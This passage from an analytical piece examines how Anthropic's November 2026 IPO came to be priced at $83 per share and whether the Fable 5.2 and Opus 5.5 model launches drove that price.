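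The plan would have raised $64 billion at the top of the range. Of the extra $17 billion, about $13 billion came from selling more shares and $4 billion from the higher price. Selling more shares usually makes it harder to raise the price, so doing both is a clear sign that investors had ordered more shares than Anthropic first offered.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. That was about 55% more than the $965 billion valuation in its private funding round in May, but a quarter less than the $2 trillion its backers had hoped for in August.

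Some investors thought the valuation was too high. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that it was "too rich for our tastes" and cited doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's lasting advantages over competitors. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or right after it, because better chances often come later.

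The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November under the symbol ANT.

### Whether the launches raised the price

Anthropic released its best model on 9 November and sold its shares above the range nine days later, which is what a successful pre-IPO launch would look like. The price also rose while technology shares were falling, so a general recovery in the market can't explain it. But several other things happened in the same weeks:

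- In early November technology shares fell sharply, and expectations of Anthropic's valuation fell with them.
- On 10 November, one day after the Fable 5.2 launch, Anthropic published its price range and disclosed its higher run rate.
- By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

The main difficulty with crediting Fable 5.2 for the further rise to $83 is that Anthropic and its banks knew about the model when they chose the $70 to $78 range, so the range should already have included most of the value they placed on it. The launch could explain the rise only if investors valued the model more highly than the banks did. Some may have done so after trying it, but within days they could also see that OpenAI had a model that scored as well on one of the main indexes.

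The size of the rise is also hard to attribute to the launch. The final price was 12% above the middle of the range. At the same revenue multiple, investors would have had to raise their forecast of 2028 revenue by about $24 billion to justify that price, well above what Anthropic earned in the whole third quarter. Nine days of sales could not have supported such a change. A launch could have raised the multiple by making investors more confident, but so could the new run rate, and the two were announced a day apart.

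The banks may also have set the range too low. They chose it during a sell-off, and Anthropic was offering so little of the company that relatively few enthusiastic buyers could push the price up. The shares could have sold for $83 under those conditions without any new model.

Reports at the time gave broader reasons for the IPO price than a single launch. Compton's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (2026) attributed the price to strong demand for Claude models and Claude Code. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that strong demand had driven the price far beyond expectations. Forlini had called the Fable 5.2 launch "critical" to restoring revenue growth, but she wrote before customers or investors had had time to respond.

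Opus 5.5 is more likely to have helped the listing, because investors could see revenue from the period after its release. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, the model's first full month on sale. Fable 5.2 can't have helped because it was not yet available.

Opus 5.5 may account for only part of that growth. Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI had shelved the flagship that would have competed with them in October. Businesses on Ramp barely increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens that month, so most of the growth must have come from customers outside that sample. Measuring Opus 5.5's effect would require Anthropic's sales by model and an estimate of what its buyers would otherwise have spent on older Claude models.

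Investors' orders can't settle the matter either, because the roadshow began only after Fable 5.2 was on sale, so there were no formal orders from before the launch to compare with later ones. Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced the delay to its next model, which is weak evidence against a large effect. Investors who had bought mainly because they expected Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI would have had a reason to sell that day.
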